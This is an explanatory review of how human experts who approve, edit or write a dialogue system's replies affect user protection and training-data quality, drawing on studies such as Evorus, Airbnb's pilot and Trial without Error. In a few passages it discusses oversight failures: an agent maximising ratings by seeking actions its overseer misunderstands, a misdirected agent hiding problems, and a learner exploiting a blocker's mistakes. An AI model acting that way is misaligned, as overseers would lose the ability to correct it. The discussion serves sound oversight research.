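# Human experts who choose or write a dialogue agent's replies during training: effects on control and data quality

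## How an expert can stand between a dialogue system and its users

A dialogue system is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, which produces text from patterns learned from a very large body of writing. In some organisations, the system drafts replies for an expert who knows the task, such as a support agent, a physician or a trained operator, and the expert decides what the user gets to read. Developers can train the next version of the system on the record of those decisions.

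Each decision the expert makes determines what one person reads today and becomes an example of how the system should answer later. A reply that is exactly right for the customer may still be a poor training example. Careful labeling can produce excellent training examples, but it may take far too long to help the person who asked.

The practice is easiest to see in customer support. Chen, Yang and colleagues noted in *On-line Dialogue Policy Learning with Companion Teaching* (2017) that support staff often pick from several recommended replies rather than type their own.

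### One refund, from question to retraining

Suppose a customer writes to a shop on 12 March to say that she posted back a pair of boots three weeks ago and still has no refund. The system finds that the warehouse logged the boots on 3 March and that, under the shop's rules, refunds arrive within 14 days of that date. It then drafts three candidate replies, which only the expert sees.

- The correct one: "Your boots reached us on 3 March. Your refund will arrive by 17 March."
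- The vague one: "Refunds can take some time. Thank you for your patience."
- The overpromise: "Sorry about the delay. We will refund you today and add £20 for the inconvenience."

The shop does not owe the customer £20. The expert can send one of the three candidate replies unchanged (a selection), change one and send the result (an edit), or ignore all three and type a new one (a written reply). The system records what happened, and days or weeks later the developers retrain the model on a batch of these records. Customers who later ask about missing refund money then get candidates from the changed model.

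*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb that follows this outline closely. When a customer writes, the system retrieves relevant documents and drafts two candidate replies. A support agent records a judgement on the candidates, and a human reviewer and a language model check the record for conflicts. The developers then use the agents' choices to retrain the model that writes the replies and the parts that find and rank documents.

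One reason to show experts candidate replies instead of having them write their own is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, as Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes an earlier example, a 2016 training scheme in which the user, rather than an expert, picked the best of several generated responses and the conversation continued from there.

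Here is what the shop's system might store in each case, on top of the conversation and the three candidates.

| Expert's action | What the customer reads | What the record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The correct candidate, word for word | Which candidate the expert chose, and an empty edit |
| Edit | "Sorry about the delay. We will refund you by 17 March." | The overpromise as the starting text, the changed text, and a distance of seven words between them |
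| Written reply | "We sent your refund this morning. It should reach your bank within two days." | The new text, a note that the expert adopted no candidate, and perhaps a reason |

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) represents each record as a triple $(x, y, y')$ of the context, the model's response, and the text after any user edits. If the user changes nothing, $y' = y$. This setup has one response per context. When there are three candidates and the expert writes a reply instead, the developers have to decide which candidates to treat it as better than. If they choose all three, they are inferring a preference that the expert never confirmed.

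Airbnb's interface collects more than the triple. Agents mark how strongly they prefer one candidate, say whether they adopted it and why, score the documents behind it, and flag knowledge that the system lacked. The flag matters for the written reply in the table because the expert learned from the payments ledger that the money had gone out, and the drafting system can't access that ledger. Without the flag, the record pairs a question about boots with a confident statement about a bank transfer.

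### How the record changes the model

A policy is the rule that maps the conversation so far to the next reply. A language model's policy gives each possible reply a probability. When asked the boots question, the shop's model might produce something like the correct reply 50% of the time, the vague one 30% and the overpromise 20%. Training changes these probabilities, and training methods differ in what information they use from the record.

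Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest method, raises the model's probability of producing each word of a target reply, given the conversation. When the expert selects the correct candidate, that candidate becomes the target. Training does not use the other two candidates, so the model gets no example of what to avoid.

Preference learning uses the rejected replies. It trains on preference pairs, each consisting of two replies to the same conversation with one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. The expert's selection yields two pairs, in which the correct reply is preferred to the vague one and to the one that overpromises. It doesn't show which of the rejected replies was worse, though that would matter a good deal to the shop.

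Lambert cautions that a "chosen" reply need only be better than the alternatives shown. Suppose the system had drafted only the vague reply and the overpromise. An expert with a long queue might well send the vague one. Preference learning can still use that record, because a vague reply is better than a false promise, but supervised fine-tuning on it would teach the model to be vague. Misra and colleagues raise the same worry about edits that improve a text only partway.

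A reward is a number that scores a reply. The shop could set it at 1 when the expert sends a candidate unchanged and 0 otherwise. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. In Lambert's introductory example, a thermostat starts by switching the heater at random and gets a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. After many rounds, it settles on heating the room when it is cold.

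Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, carried this vocabulary over to conversation. The state is the dialogue so far, the action is the answer that the bot gives, and the reward is 1 when a teacher rewards a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They compared two ways of using the rewards. One imitates the rewarded answers and throws the rest away, which comes close to supervised fine-tuning. The other, an algorithm named REINFORCE, scales each update by

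$$r - b$$

where $r$ is the reward that the answer received and $b$ is the reward that the model expected. If the shop's expert has been approving about half of the refund candidates, $b$ is around 0.5. An approved reply then gets a push of +0.5 and the overpromise gets a push of −0.5, so failures teach something too. The feedback in this study did train the bot. It came from a simulator in some experiments and from crowdworkers in others.

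No expert can score every reply a model tries during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, on the preference pairs to do the scoring. Lambert gives the usual order as fine-tuning on example answers, training the reward model, and then reinforcement learning against it. In the last step, the shop's model may produce thousands of refund replies that nobody reads, each with a score that estimates what the expert would have preferred.

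Misra and colleagues show that a single edit can provide data for all of these methods. The edited text can serve as a supervised target, the original and edited texts form a preference pair, and the distance between them, with its sign flipped, can serve as a reward. For the edit in the table, the distance is seven, because the expert replaced three words and deleted four. But this distance measures only the amount of editing. Swapping one polite closing for another could easily produce the same distance, and it would not have saved the shop £20.

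### Before the reply goes out, alongside it, or long after

An expert can enter the process at quite different moments, and descriptions of "human-in-the-loop" systems often blur them.

Under an approval gate, an expert must approve each reply before it reaches the user, so this is the only arrangement that can keep the overpromise off the customer's screen. Chen and colleagues built their method around when the teacher steps in. In one version, the teacher replaces the system's action before it reaches the user. In another, the teacher lets the action through and then scores it, which they note happens only after any hazardous action has occurred. They tested both versions in simulation, with artificial users looking for restaurants. For the first 1,500 turns, the teacher was an already trained policy that succeeded 78% of the time, and the learning policy also trained on its actions. When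 the teacher replaced actions and the system also received a predicted score, average success during training stayed above 70%. Replacement alone did about as well, though replacing actions takes more of the teacher's time than scoring them. The experiment supports the logic of a gate, but it had no human teacher or real users, so it doesn't show how well a person would run one.

Several people can share the decision about which replies reach the user. In *Evorus*, Huang, Chang and Bigham (2018) ran a phone and computer assistant of the same name for five months. It collected candidate replies from chatbots and paid crowdworkers, and the workers then voted on them. An upvote added 1 to a candidate's score and a downvote subtracted 0.5, and the system sent the candidate to the user once its score reached 0.4 times the number of workers present. Workers automatically upvoted their own proposals,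 so with two workers present, when the threshold was 0.8, one worker's own vote was enough to send whatever that worker had typed. At least three workers were present for about 78% of the crowd's messages, so roughly a fifth could be sent without needing a second worker's vote. The votes also trained an automatic voter and the component that chooses which chatbots to consult, but they did not train a model that writes replies.

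A gate can also cover only some of what a system does. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, describe a system at the company T-Tech that first learns from logs of operators at work and then proposes actions for them to approve. In that second stage the system may click through screens by itself, but sending a message or ending a conversation needs an operator's consent. Operators' corrections went back into training the policy, and their approvals and overrides trained a critic, a model that predicts whether an operator would accept a proposal. (An override isn't always a verdict of error: 37.2% of rejections reflected operators' preferences or optional steps.)

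Labelling replies during or just after a live conversation differs from stepping in before the customer sees them, even when the same person does both at the same desk. If the system has already told the customer about the £20, labelling the reply "wrong" improves the next model but doesn't undo the promise. Someone can write again to correct it, but the customer has already read it. In one of Li and colleagues' sample dialogues, the teacher asks who acted in *Licence to Kill*, the bot answers "Billy Madison", and the teacher then supplies the correct answer, Timothy Dalton.

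In Airbnb's system, a support agent decides whether to adopt each candidate reply and also fills in labels. The agent stands between the system and the customer no matter when the labelling happens. Zhao and colleagues tested the timing of the labels on about 2,000 cases. Labelling during the conversation rather than afterwards raised agreement on the flag for missing knowledge from 63.9% to 76.5%, but made a negligible difference for preferences, adoption decisions and document relevance. A company could therefore let its experts fill in most of the labels later without much loss to the data, but they would still have to approve each reply before it is sent.

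Offline labelling works on conversations that are already over. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, trained a support model, also at T-Tech, on 4,270 historical conversations, using the operators' original replies as reference material for the reward. This process can't help the customers in those conversations, but because nobody is waiting, someone has time to check each reply against the documents before a model learns from it. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (2021) favours offline collection for a similar reason: some feedback from end users is misleading.

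The words "online" and "offline" cause much of the confusion. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "offline" for learning from a fixed set of human preferences gathered beforehand, and "online" for learning that gathers more preferences during training. Neither term indicates whether a user is waiting for a reply. A firm can do online learning with hired annotators and no customers, or have experts approve every reply to its customers for a year before training anything on the archive. An arrangement can protect users only if the expert acts before the reply goes out, and how well it protects them depends on the expert's attention.

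Some people favour putting an expert in this position because they think approval keeps people in control of a system while it is still learning. Others, including Zhao and colleagues, favour it because they think the choices experts make in real work are the best training data available. A third group thinks experts' replies themselves need checking before a model learns from them. Stoianov and colleagues found that about a quarter of the factual claims in operators' replies were not fully supported by the sources available to their system, and *Actionable Feedback* (2026) warns against treating every edit a clinician makes as a correct target. The three groups disagree on five questions, which the boots example illustrates. How much can a policy learn from one click on the 17 March reply? If experts keep striking out the £20, does the system learn to stop promising money, or does it learn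 something else? Would a busy expert notice the £20? Is she a better judge of the reply than the customer, a crowdworker or another AI model? And what happens at the handover, when some refund replies start going out without her approval?

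## The view that expert approval keeps people in control while the system learns

A system that learns by trial and error has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. The shop's policy, for example, gets no signal against promising £20 until it has promised someone £20. People who favour an approval gate want an expert to catch that first mistake before the customer sees it, and the developers to train the policy on the correction. They think the gate helps most early in training, when the policy is at its worst.

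Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) made the strongest claim of this kind in *Trial without Error*. They argued that in model-free reinforcement learning, where the learner can discover an action's consequences only by taking it, a human ready to step in was the only existing way to prevent every catastrophe. Developers could let the policy make its mistakes in a simulator, but nobody can simulate people accurately enough for many tasks. They could also start the policy off on human demonstrations, which makes it much safer than a random one, but later reinforcement learning can bring the dangerous behaviour back. Starting policies have improved a great deal since 2017. A current language model can write a passable refund reply before any expert corrects it, although it still hasn't learned what a particular shop owes its customers.

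Chen and colleagues add a practical reason, which is that users leave if the first version of a system is bad, and the system then has nobody to learn from. They judge learning in live service by its safety (whether the policy is good enough for real users while it learns) and its efficiency (how soon the policy reaches a satisfactory level). They treat safety as a precondition for efficiency.

Some people want the same safeguard for far more capable systems. Schulman (2023), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, proposed that an AI system should ask a human before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, rather than just click "Okay", and the system might even have to quiz them to check.

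### Approval as the agent's aim

In 2014 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed building approval into the way an agent chooses what to do. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

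$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[\text{Hugh's rating of } a]$$

A goal-directed agent instead picks whatever it expects to serve its goal best. If the shop gave its system the goal of high customer satisfaction scores, the system might promise the £20 because customers like receiving money. An approval-directed system would not make the promise if it could predict that the expert would rate it badly.

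Christiano mainly argues that this design fails gracefully. If the overseer is bored and rates carelessly, the agent becomes a lacklustre assistant, and someone soon notices. By contrast, if developers give a capable agent the wrong goal, it may work against its users and have a reason to hide the problem. Developers also commit to very little in advance when they rely on approval, because the overseer can approve changes to the agent's design, or even a better overseer.

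In most cases, though, Hugh doesn't rate Arthur's actions. Arthur acts on a prediction of the rating, which lets one Hugh oversee many agents. So approval-directed agents don't need an approval gate, and whatever control they offer depends on how good the prediction is. Christiano suggests partly restoring the gate when the stakes are high, by having Hugh sometimes make Arthur ask him even if Arthur already knows the answer. That way, Arthur also asks when he only thinks he knows.

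Hugh's rating scale also affects which risks Arthur takes. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best option and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for waiting and 0 for a collapse, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but waiting has 0.995, so Arthur waits. The reward in the boots example, which was 1 for a candidate sent unchanged and 0 otherwise, has the same problem as Hugh's first scale because it gives a false promise the same score as a clumsy greeting.

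The Arbital essay offers an argument without experimental evidence, and Christiano acknowledges its gaps. The agent, Arthur, only does what looks good to both himself and his overseer, Hugh, so a weak overseer limits a strong agent. Hugh might also rate an action highly because he doesn't understand it, and an agent that maximises ratings could seek out such actions. Christiano's remedy is to make Arthur's internal reasoning steps subject to approval as well. He says the most important open question is probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent this way without it developing internal goals.

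### Ought's market for contributions

Ought's 2017 plan, *Dialog Markets*, would have had people, programs and learned models work on the same conversation. The organisation wanted to use machine learning to help people think through hard personal questions, such as how to find a better job. The person asking would see an ordinary chat, while contributors would use a workspace behind it, a shared page of notes that any of them could edit.

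A companion piece, Ought's *Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace*, explains what the notes are for. A transcript leaves out the thinking between one message and the next. A doctor might choose her next question by weighing several diagnoses, but the transcript would give a model only the question to train on. Edits to the workspace would supply a training example for each step in that thinking. They would also let an expert correct one faulty step without writing the whole reply. In the boots case, the expert could add "the payments ledger shows that the money left this morning", and the next model would have the reason for her reply as well as its wording.

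Users would pledge money, and the market would divide it among contributors according to how much they had helped. Because checking every small edit could easily cost more than the edit was worth, Ought planned to evaluate a few contributions in great depth and train a model to predict the value of the rest. The payments would also serve as rewards for reinforcement learning, and a bot could skip a contribution if it predicted that it would lose money on it. People's own contributions would be training data from the start.

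Ought presented this as a long-term project and reported no trial. The project also offers looser control than mandatory approval would. In the companion piece, adding a note that begins "@alice" sends the message to Alice, and no rule requires an expert to approve it first. People could read and change everything in the workspace, but a bad message might be sent before anyone had read it.

### Companion teaching, turn by turn

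In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a restaurant simulation, software played both the user and the teacher. At each turn, the policy chose among 16 kinds of action. It lost 1 point per turn and gained 30 for a successful conversation, so a success in eight turns scored 22 points. Conversations could last at most 20 turns.

The teacher sees the system's summary of what the user wants before deciding whether to replace the policy's action. The system then stores the situation $s_t$, the action that actually went out $a_t$, the reward $r'_t$ and the next situation $s_{t+1}$. The policy keeps an estimate $Q(s_t, a_t)$ of the total reward that will follow an action, and training moves this estimate towards

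$$r'_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1}, a)$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. So the policy doesn't take the teacher's action to be correct. It treats the action as one of its own experiments and learns from what happened next. If conversations tend to fail after the teacher's choice, the estimate for that choice falls. The action that the teacher replaced leaves no trace in this memory, whereas some other learning algorithms do count an override against the replaced action.

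The most successful version also used the teacher's actions to train a second model, which predicted what the teacher would do. While the teacher was acting, each of its actions earned 1 extra point. After it left, the policy gained up to 1 point per turn for matching the second model's prediction and lost up to 1 point for departing from it. For example, if the second model gave an 80% probability that the teacher would ask about price, asking about price would score $-1 + 0.8 = -0.2$, and anything else would score $-1 - 0.8 = -1.8$. This is close to a small-scale version of Christiano's proposal, in which a prediction of the overseer's choice guides the learner when the overseer is absent.

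The predicted score added little protection for users during training, but it made the policy learn faster. After 500 conversations, Chen and colleagues tested the policy without the teacher, and it succeeded nearly 70% of the time. They reported that this was 22.4% higher than a policy trained without a teacher and about 10% higher than one whose teacher only replaced actions.

These results come from three runs, with all the teaching at the start and a teacher that never got tired or distracted. Short bursts of failures also have little effect on the safety measure, because each point on the training curve averages the previous 1,000 conversations. If the system failed 50 users in a row, a 75% success rate would fall by less than four percentage points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking* (2020) later applied companion teaching to the component that tracks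 what the user wants, and its learners needed almost 10,000 conversations to settle.

### Real users and paid workers

Evorus and its predecessor, Chorus, used a form of this idea with members of the public. In Chorus, paid workers wrote every reply, and a reply was sent once 40% of the workers present supported it. The workers were not experts in the user's problem. The system had recruited them minutes earlier from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (Huang, Lasecki and colleagues, 2016) describes Chorus's first month, when 59 users held 320 sessions. At that point the votes only filtered replies, stopping about a tenth of what workers proposed.

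To keep replies quick, Chorus let workers send messages without anyone else's agreement when only one or two workers had arrived. This let malicious workers bypass the vote. One worker answered a user's question about how to back up a database with a link to a comedy video. Another told a user that the system needed to "verify" his real name.

Evorus kept the voting and automated parts of the work around it. Of its first four chatbots, one sent stock phrases at random, one took lines from television interviews, and one was Cleverbot, an existing chatbot. The fourth looked for past user messages whose words were close in meaning to those of the new message, and offered a reply that workers had approved then. It started with 3,814 user messages from Chorus and used only replies that nobody had downvoted.

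Workers' votes also trained the component that decides which chatbot to call. It begins with an estimate of how often workers accept each bot's proposals:

$$P(\text{bot}) \approx \frac{\text{accepted messages} + 24.9}{\text{user messages} + 83}$$

A new bot starts with a score of 0.3, which rises to about 0.35 if workers accept its proposals for 40 of the next 100 user messages. The system multiplies this score by how closely a new message resembles those the bot has answered successfully. It also calls a random lower-ranked bot so that new bots get tried.

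The automatic voter learned from 1,682 Chorus messages that workers had approved and 674 that they had voted down. In testing, it recognised 98% of the good messages but only 13% of the bad ones, so Huang and colleagues let it cast only upvotes. They also raised the confidence it needed before voting, to a level where about 82% of its upvotes in testing agreed with the crowd. It voted only on messages that workers had written, and in the first phase each of those still needed at least one human upvote. The voter therefore took over some of the approving but left all of the objecting, which is the purpose of an approval gate, to people.

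The five-month deployment had 80 participants and 281 conversations, but the test of automation was smaller than that. The researchers switched off all automation in 129 conversations for comparison. Another 113 took place in the first automated phase, and the remaining 39 in a second phase, in which a random half had automation.

In the first phase, bots supplied 12.44% of the replies that users received, or about two per conversation. Workers accepted 72% of each other's proposals and between 31% and 42% of the bots'. The bot with the highest acceptance rate sent random stock phrases, such as "Can you provide some more details?", which rarely sound wrong whatever the user has asked. In the second phase, a bot's reply needed two human votes instead of one, and the bot that reused past answers ranked first. A bot can get a high acceptance rate just by sending replies that nobody objects to,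 though requiring more votes seems to make this harder.

Eight crowdworkers rated the quality of each of 100 conversations from the first phase and the comparison period on a five-point scale.

| Average rating | 46 conversations without automation | 54 conversations with accepted bot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.47 | 3.57 |
| Clarity | 4.04 | 3.74 |
| Responsiveness | 3.88 | 3.52 |
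| Comfort | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Huang and colleagues take this to mean that automation did no harm. That's fair for satisfaction and comfort, but clarity and responsiveness fell by about three times as much as the other two rose. In the second phase, four users of automated conversations gave an average rating of 4.5 out of 5 and nine users of crowd-only conversations gave 4.0, but thirteen ratings are too few to show whether automation did harm.

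### Cost and delay

Critics often accept that approval is safer but object that it is impractical. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) reviews why having a human in the loop is critical for preventing well-known failures but isn't a practical solution. Christiano agrees in part. In *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, a Future of Life Institute grant summary, he wrote that human control of each decision becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI improves. Schulman also expects a lot of pressure to drop his own proposal, because it would slow things down.

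With automation, the average price of a reply in Evorus fell by about a third, from $0.211 to $0.142, and the number of human upvotes behind each reply fell from 1.23 to 1.06. Automated conversations contained more replies, however, so the saving per conversation was smaller. Multiplying the averages gives a drop from about $2.74 to $2.20, or roughly a fifth. The periods with and without automation came one after the other, so changes in who was using or working on the system may explain some of the difference.

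The savings also came from the looser approval rule. In the second phase, when bots' replies needed two votes and bots made proposals more often, each reply sent had received an average of 1.90 human upvotes, well above the level with no automation. Huang and colleagues treated that phase as exploratory and didn't compare its costs, but it suggests that a stricter approval rule can use up the labour that automation saves.

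The Evorus paper gives no response times, so it does not answer the objection that human approval delays replies. Chorus users waited 72 seconds on average for the first human reply. A later set-up cut the cost per session from about $5 to $2.29 but increased the wait to 110 seconds. Much of that delay came from finding workers after the user had written. A support agent is already at her desk and would otherwise type the reply herself, so approving a good candidate may well be faster for her, though this was not tested with either system.

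Christiano's own answer, in *human in the counterfactual loop*, is to consult a person very rarely. Whenever a system needs feedback, it would ask with a probability of, say, 0.001% and otherwise act on its prediction of the person's reply. At that rate, a shop that sends 100,000 replies would consult its expert about once. He concedes that a system with a weak understanding of people will make errors that a real overseer would have caught. In robotics, *UniIntervene++* (2026) takes a middle course, using a learned agent to decide when to interrupt a robot and what to do instead, while a human can take over if needed. Companies that automate customer support in stages must similarly decide when an expert can stop approving every reply.

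### Rare and serious errors

The best evidence on serious errors comes from video games. Saunders and colleagues picked three Atari games and defined one outcome in each as a catastrophe, such as losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and penalized the learner. The researcher's decisions were also used to train a second model, the Blocker, which then permanently replaced the human.

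The learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight, but none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* with it. In *Road Runner*, where the dangers were more varied, oversight reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but the learner found situations in which the Blocker made mistakes.

In another comparison, some learners received the penalties but were free to carry out the bad action. Their catastrophes became less frequent but never stopped. In *Pong*, the learner gradually forgot the penalty and had to repeat the action to relearn it. For a learner like that, training on corrections doesn't replace the gate, and someone or something has to keep blocking bad actions. The researchers estimated, though, that their method would need years of human time in other Atari games.

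They also chose only catastrophes that a watcher could prevent at the last moment. The £20 promise is one of these, because an expert who reads the candidate reply can strike it out. Other harms build up slowly. Five polite replies, each fine on its own, could keep a customer talking until the deadline for returning her boots has passed, and an expert who approves one reply at a time might never find one to reject.

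None of the dialogue studies set out to measure errors of either sort. In companion teaching, every failed conversation counts the same. Huang and colleagues mention some invalid bot replies that got past the vote, such as telling a user who asked about the new iPhone that "There is no iPhone 7." They saw nothing like the case of Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages, and they credit the structure of Evorus with making that less likely. But the first automated phase had only 113 conversations. If one conversation in 40 contained a serious error, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none in that phase. At the same rate, a shop with 10,000 conversations a month would have 250 with serious errors.

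## The view that experts' live choices make the best training data

An approval gate creates a record of every reply that experts approve, change or replace. Some developers value that record more than the protection the gate provides. They think a support agent with a real customer waiting produces better training data than a hired annotator who reads the same conversation a month later. They also think the data costs almost nothing, because the company already pays the agent to answer.

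In the boots case, the expert can see in the payments ledger that the refund left this morning. An annotator working from the archive has only the conversation, the shop's rules and the three candidates, and would probably mark the 17 March reply as the best. That label is reasonable, but it trains the system on a reply that leaves out the news the customer most wanted. If the expert approves the £20 reply, she or a colleague will have to handle the complaint when the money doesn't arrive, whereas the annotator won't face any complaints. When she ignores the candidates and types a reply about the bank transfer, she shows the developers which fact their system was missing.

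Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the argument about cost in *Trace2Policy*, which concerns auditors who rule on liability for damaged parcels at a large logistics carrier. The auditors already examine every case, so their decisions are "natural ground truth at zero marginal cost". The developers compared a program's verdicts with the auditors' and sorted the errors by cause: no rule covered the case, a rule was wrong, or two rules conflicted. They learned this way that a comment beginning with "C:" was a sign of approval, an undocumented convention. They used the auditors' decisions to correct written rules, not to train a model. On 1,462 cases held back for testing, the program matched the auditors 77.3% of the time. Approving everything would have scored 76.6% but would have missed every rejection.

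Ordinary users seldom give developers this much information. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes an information assistant at NVIDIA whose users could give each answer a thumbs up or down. Of 495 thumbs-down votes, the developers traced 26 to questions sent to the wrong part of the system and an estimated 16 to faulty rewording of the question. They put the other 453 in a category called "other errors". A support agent who notes that the refund policy was missing has already done part of the diagnosis.

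### The Airbnb pilot

Zhao and colleagues tried the idea at Airbnb with 40 support agents, whose choices determined what customers read and also trained the system's models. The agents answered US customers through a messaging channel where replies were due within hours. They annotated more than 5,000 cases, about 11 each per day, on top of their usual work.

The interface showed two candidate replies in random order, so that a habit of clicking the left-hand one wouldn't look like a preference for one model. The agent recorded up to four kinds of annotation: preference (slightly better, better or significantly better), adoption, knowledge relevance (the score for the documents) and missing knowledge.

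In one example from the paper, a guest has been charged for a reservation that the host hasn't yet accepted. To explain the charge, the agent needs the reservation's status, "Pending", and an internal note that hosts have 24 hours to respond. The agent picks both from a searchable knowledge base and fills in the status by hand.

The comparison was with Airbnb's earlier, offline workflow, in which annotators used spreadsheets and a general labelling program to label a mixture of logged and simulated conversations. The live workflow cut the time needed to update the models from three months to weeks. That is an advantage for a company whose policies keep changing, even if the labels are no better.

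Zhao and colleagues argue that the live workflow produces better labels than offline annotation. Human reviewers and a language model checked for conflicts between an agent's labels and the reply the agent sent, such as preferring candidate A but sending candidate B. Agreement was higher in the live workflow than offline for preferences (0.832 vs. 0.635), adoption (0.775 vs. 0.721) and knowledge relevance (0.923 vs. 0.436). These scores measure whether the labels fit the agent's own behaviour, so an agent who misremembers the refund policy, marks the wrong document as relevant and then tells the customer the wrong thing would still score perfectly.

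The developers then trained one set of models on the offline labels and another on the live ones, and compared both with Airbnb's existing system. Their measures included recall@75, the share of all relevant documents that appear among the first 75 retrieved, and precision@8, the share of the top eight that are relevant. Another measure, citation correctness, is the number of documents cited by both the model and a person divided by the number cited by either.

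| Measure | Existing system | Offline labels | Live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Precision@8 | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Citation correctness | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Response correctness | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Zhao and colleagues' abstract reports gains over the existing system, including 11.7% for recall, 14.8% for precision and 8.4% for helpfulness. Offline labels had already produced between 41% and 70% of the improvement on each measure, so the part that might be due to live work is much smaller. The helpfulness score comes from AI judges whose judgments matched those of Airbnb's experts about 80% of the time, and a difference of 0.022 between two models is small given that level of agreement.

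People preferred the live-trained model's replies in 60.12% of comparisons and the existing system's in 33.32%. The acceptance rate, which Airbnb calls the adoption rate, rose by 4.5%. The increase is probably the paper's most practical result, because it reflects what agents were willing to use. But Zhao and colleagues report neither result for the model trained on offline labels, which might have raised acceptance too.

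The benefit also depended on the model the developers started with. When they repeated the training on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), helpfulness rose from 0.373 to 0.636. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, it rose only from 0.632 to 0.644, though citations improved more. Companies that start with a much stronger model today might gain less in helpfulness from this kind of data, and more from what their agents can tell them about missing or wrongly cited documents.

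Retraining on a mixture of old and new annotations worked better than retraining on the new ones alone. Precision was 8% better on older cases and 4% better even on recent ones.

### Preferring a reply and being willing to send it

In a separate experiment, the developers trained the reply-writing model only on pairs where an agent had marked one candidate as "better" or "significantly better". Helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but citation correctness fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only the pairs in which the agent had also adopted the reply, citation correctness rose to 0.137 and helpfulness fell to 0.718, both above their starting values.

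An agent comparing two replies might prefer the warmer one even if both cited the wrong document. To adopt a reply, the agent has to be willing to send it to a customer, which seems to have screened out some pleasant but badly sourced replies, though the paper doesn't test this explanation. The result is still some of the best evidence that labels are more useful when the person giving them is responsible for a real reply, because the agents, the tool and the customers were the same and only the use of the adoption decision changed.

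But filtering by adoption lost two-thirds of the gain in helpfulness. Part of that loss may be an artefact of the scoring, because one of the two AI judges of helpfulness was trained on preference labels and could be expected to favour a model trained on more such labels.

Even when experts were responsible for their choices, their labels needed filtering before training. A language model checked whether each example followed the instructions in the prompt and whether the agent's labels fitted the reply. This filter removed 14.3% of the examples meant for the document models and 34.5% of those meant for the reply-writing model. When the developers trained on the same batches without the filter, recall fell from 0.708 to 0.670 and citation correctness from 0.131 to 0.112, while helpfulness and response correctness barely changed.

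The models trained on unfiltered live labels match the offline-trained models to the third decimal place on recall, precision and citation correctness. That could be a coincidence or a reporting error. If the figures are right, live labels had no advantage on those three measures until an AI model had removed the bad ones. That would count against the view that a waiting customer is enough to make an expert's labels good.

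Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), another Airbnb team, take a similar view of edits in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*. Their system drafts notes about a case during the conversation. Agents correct the notes, and their edits train the next model. Wu and colleagues point out that some edits reflect only an agent's taste or the needs of one case. They therefore checked the edited notes with a language model and a sample of human reviews, had a stronger model rewrite those that failed, and kept only the pairs where the edit had clearly improved the note. Training on 8,000 of these examples raised the overall quality score from 0.879 to 0.885, a small but statistically significant gain that came mostly from more complete notes. Conciseness and truthfulness hardly changed.

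### Learning from what the system didn't know

The flag for missing knowledge would be the hardest part of the live record to get any other way. When two candidate replies both leave out the bank transfer, a preference between them can teach the model about tone or length, but the model can't learn from any number of such comparisons that the money has gone.

Airbnb uses the flags mainly to improve document retrieval. The retrieval model turns a customer's question and each passage in the knowledge base into a list of 1,024 numbers, then fetches the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's. Developers train it on positive examples, which are passages that agents marked as relevant or helpful and content that agents supplied themselves. For negative examples, they use passages that agents marked as irrelevant and random ones from the same batch. If an agent flags the shop's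 rule on late refunds as missing, training makes the list for the question about the boots more similar to the list for that rule, so the next customer with the same question is more likely to get an answer based on the rule.

This works when the missing item is a document that the system failed to find. If the agent relied on a fact from the payments ledger, better retrieval won't help until someone connects the ledger to the system. If the agent relied on something that no one has written down, someone has to write it down first. The flag is useful in all three cases, but in the last two it is more a request to the developers than an example for the model.

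Zhao and colleagues do not measure how much the flags improved the models. Their main comparison between live and offline training used the other three kinds of annotation, because the offline tools had no good way to record missing knowledge. So the argument that live experts expose gaps rests on sound reasoning and the quality of the flags, and nobody has yet isolated the flags' effect on later replies.

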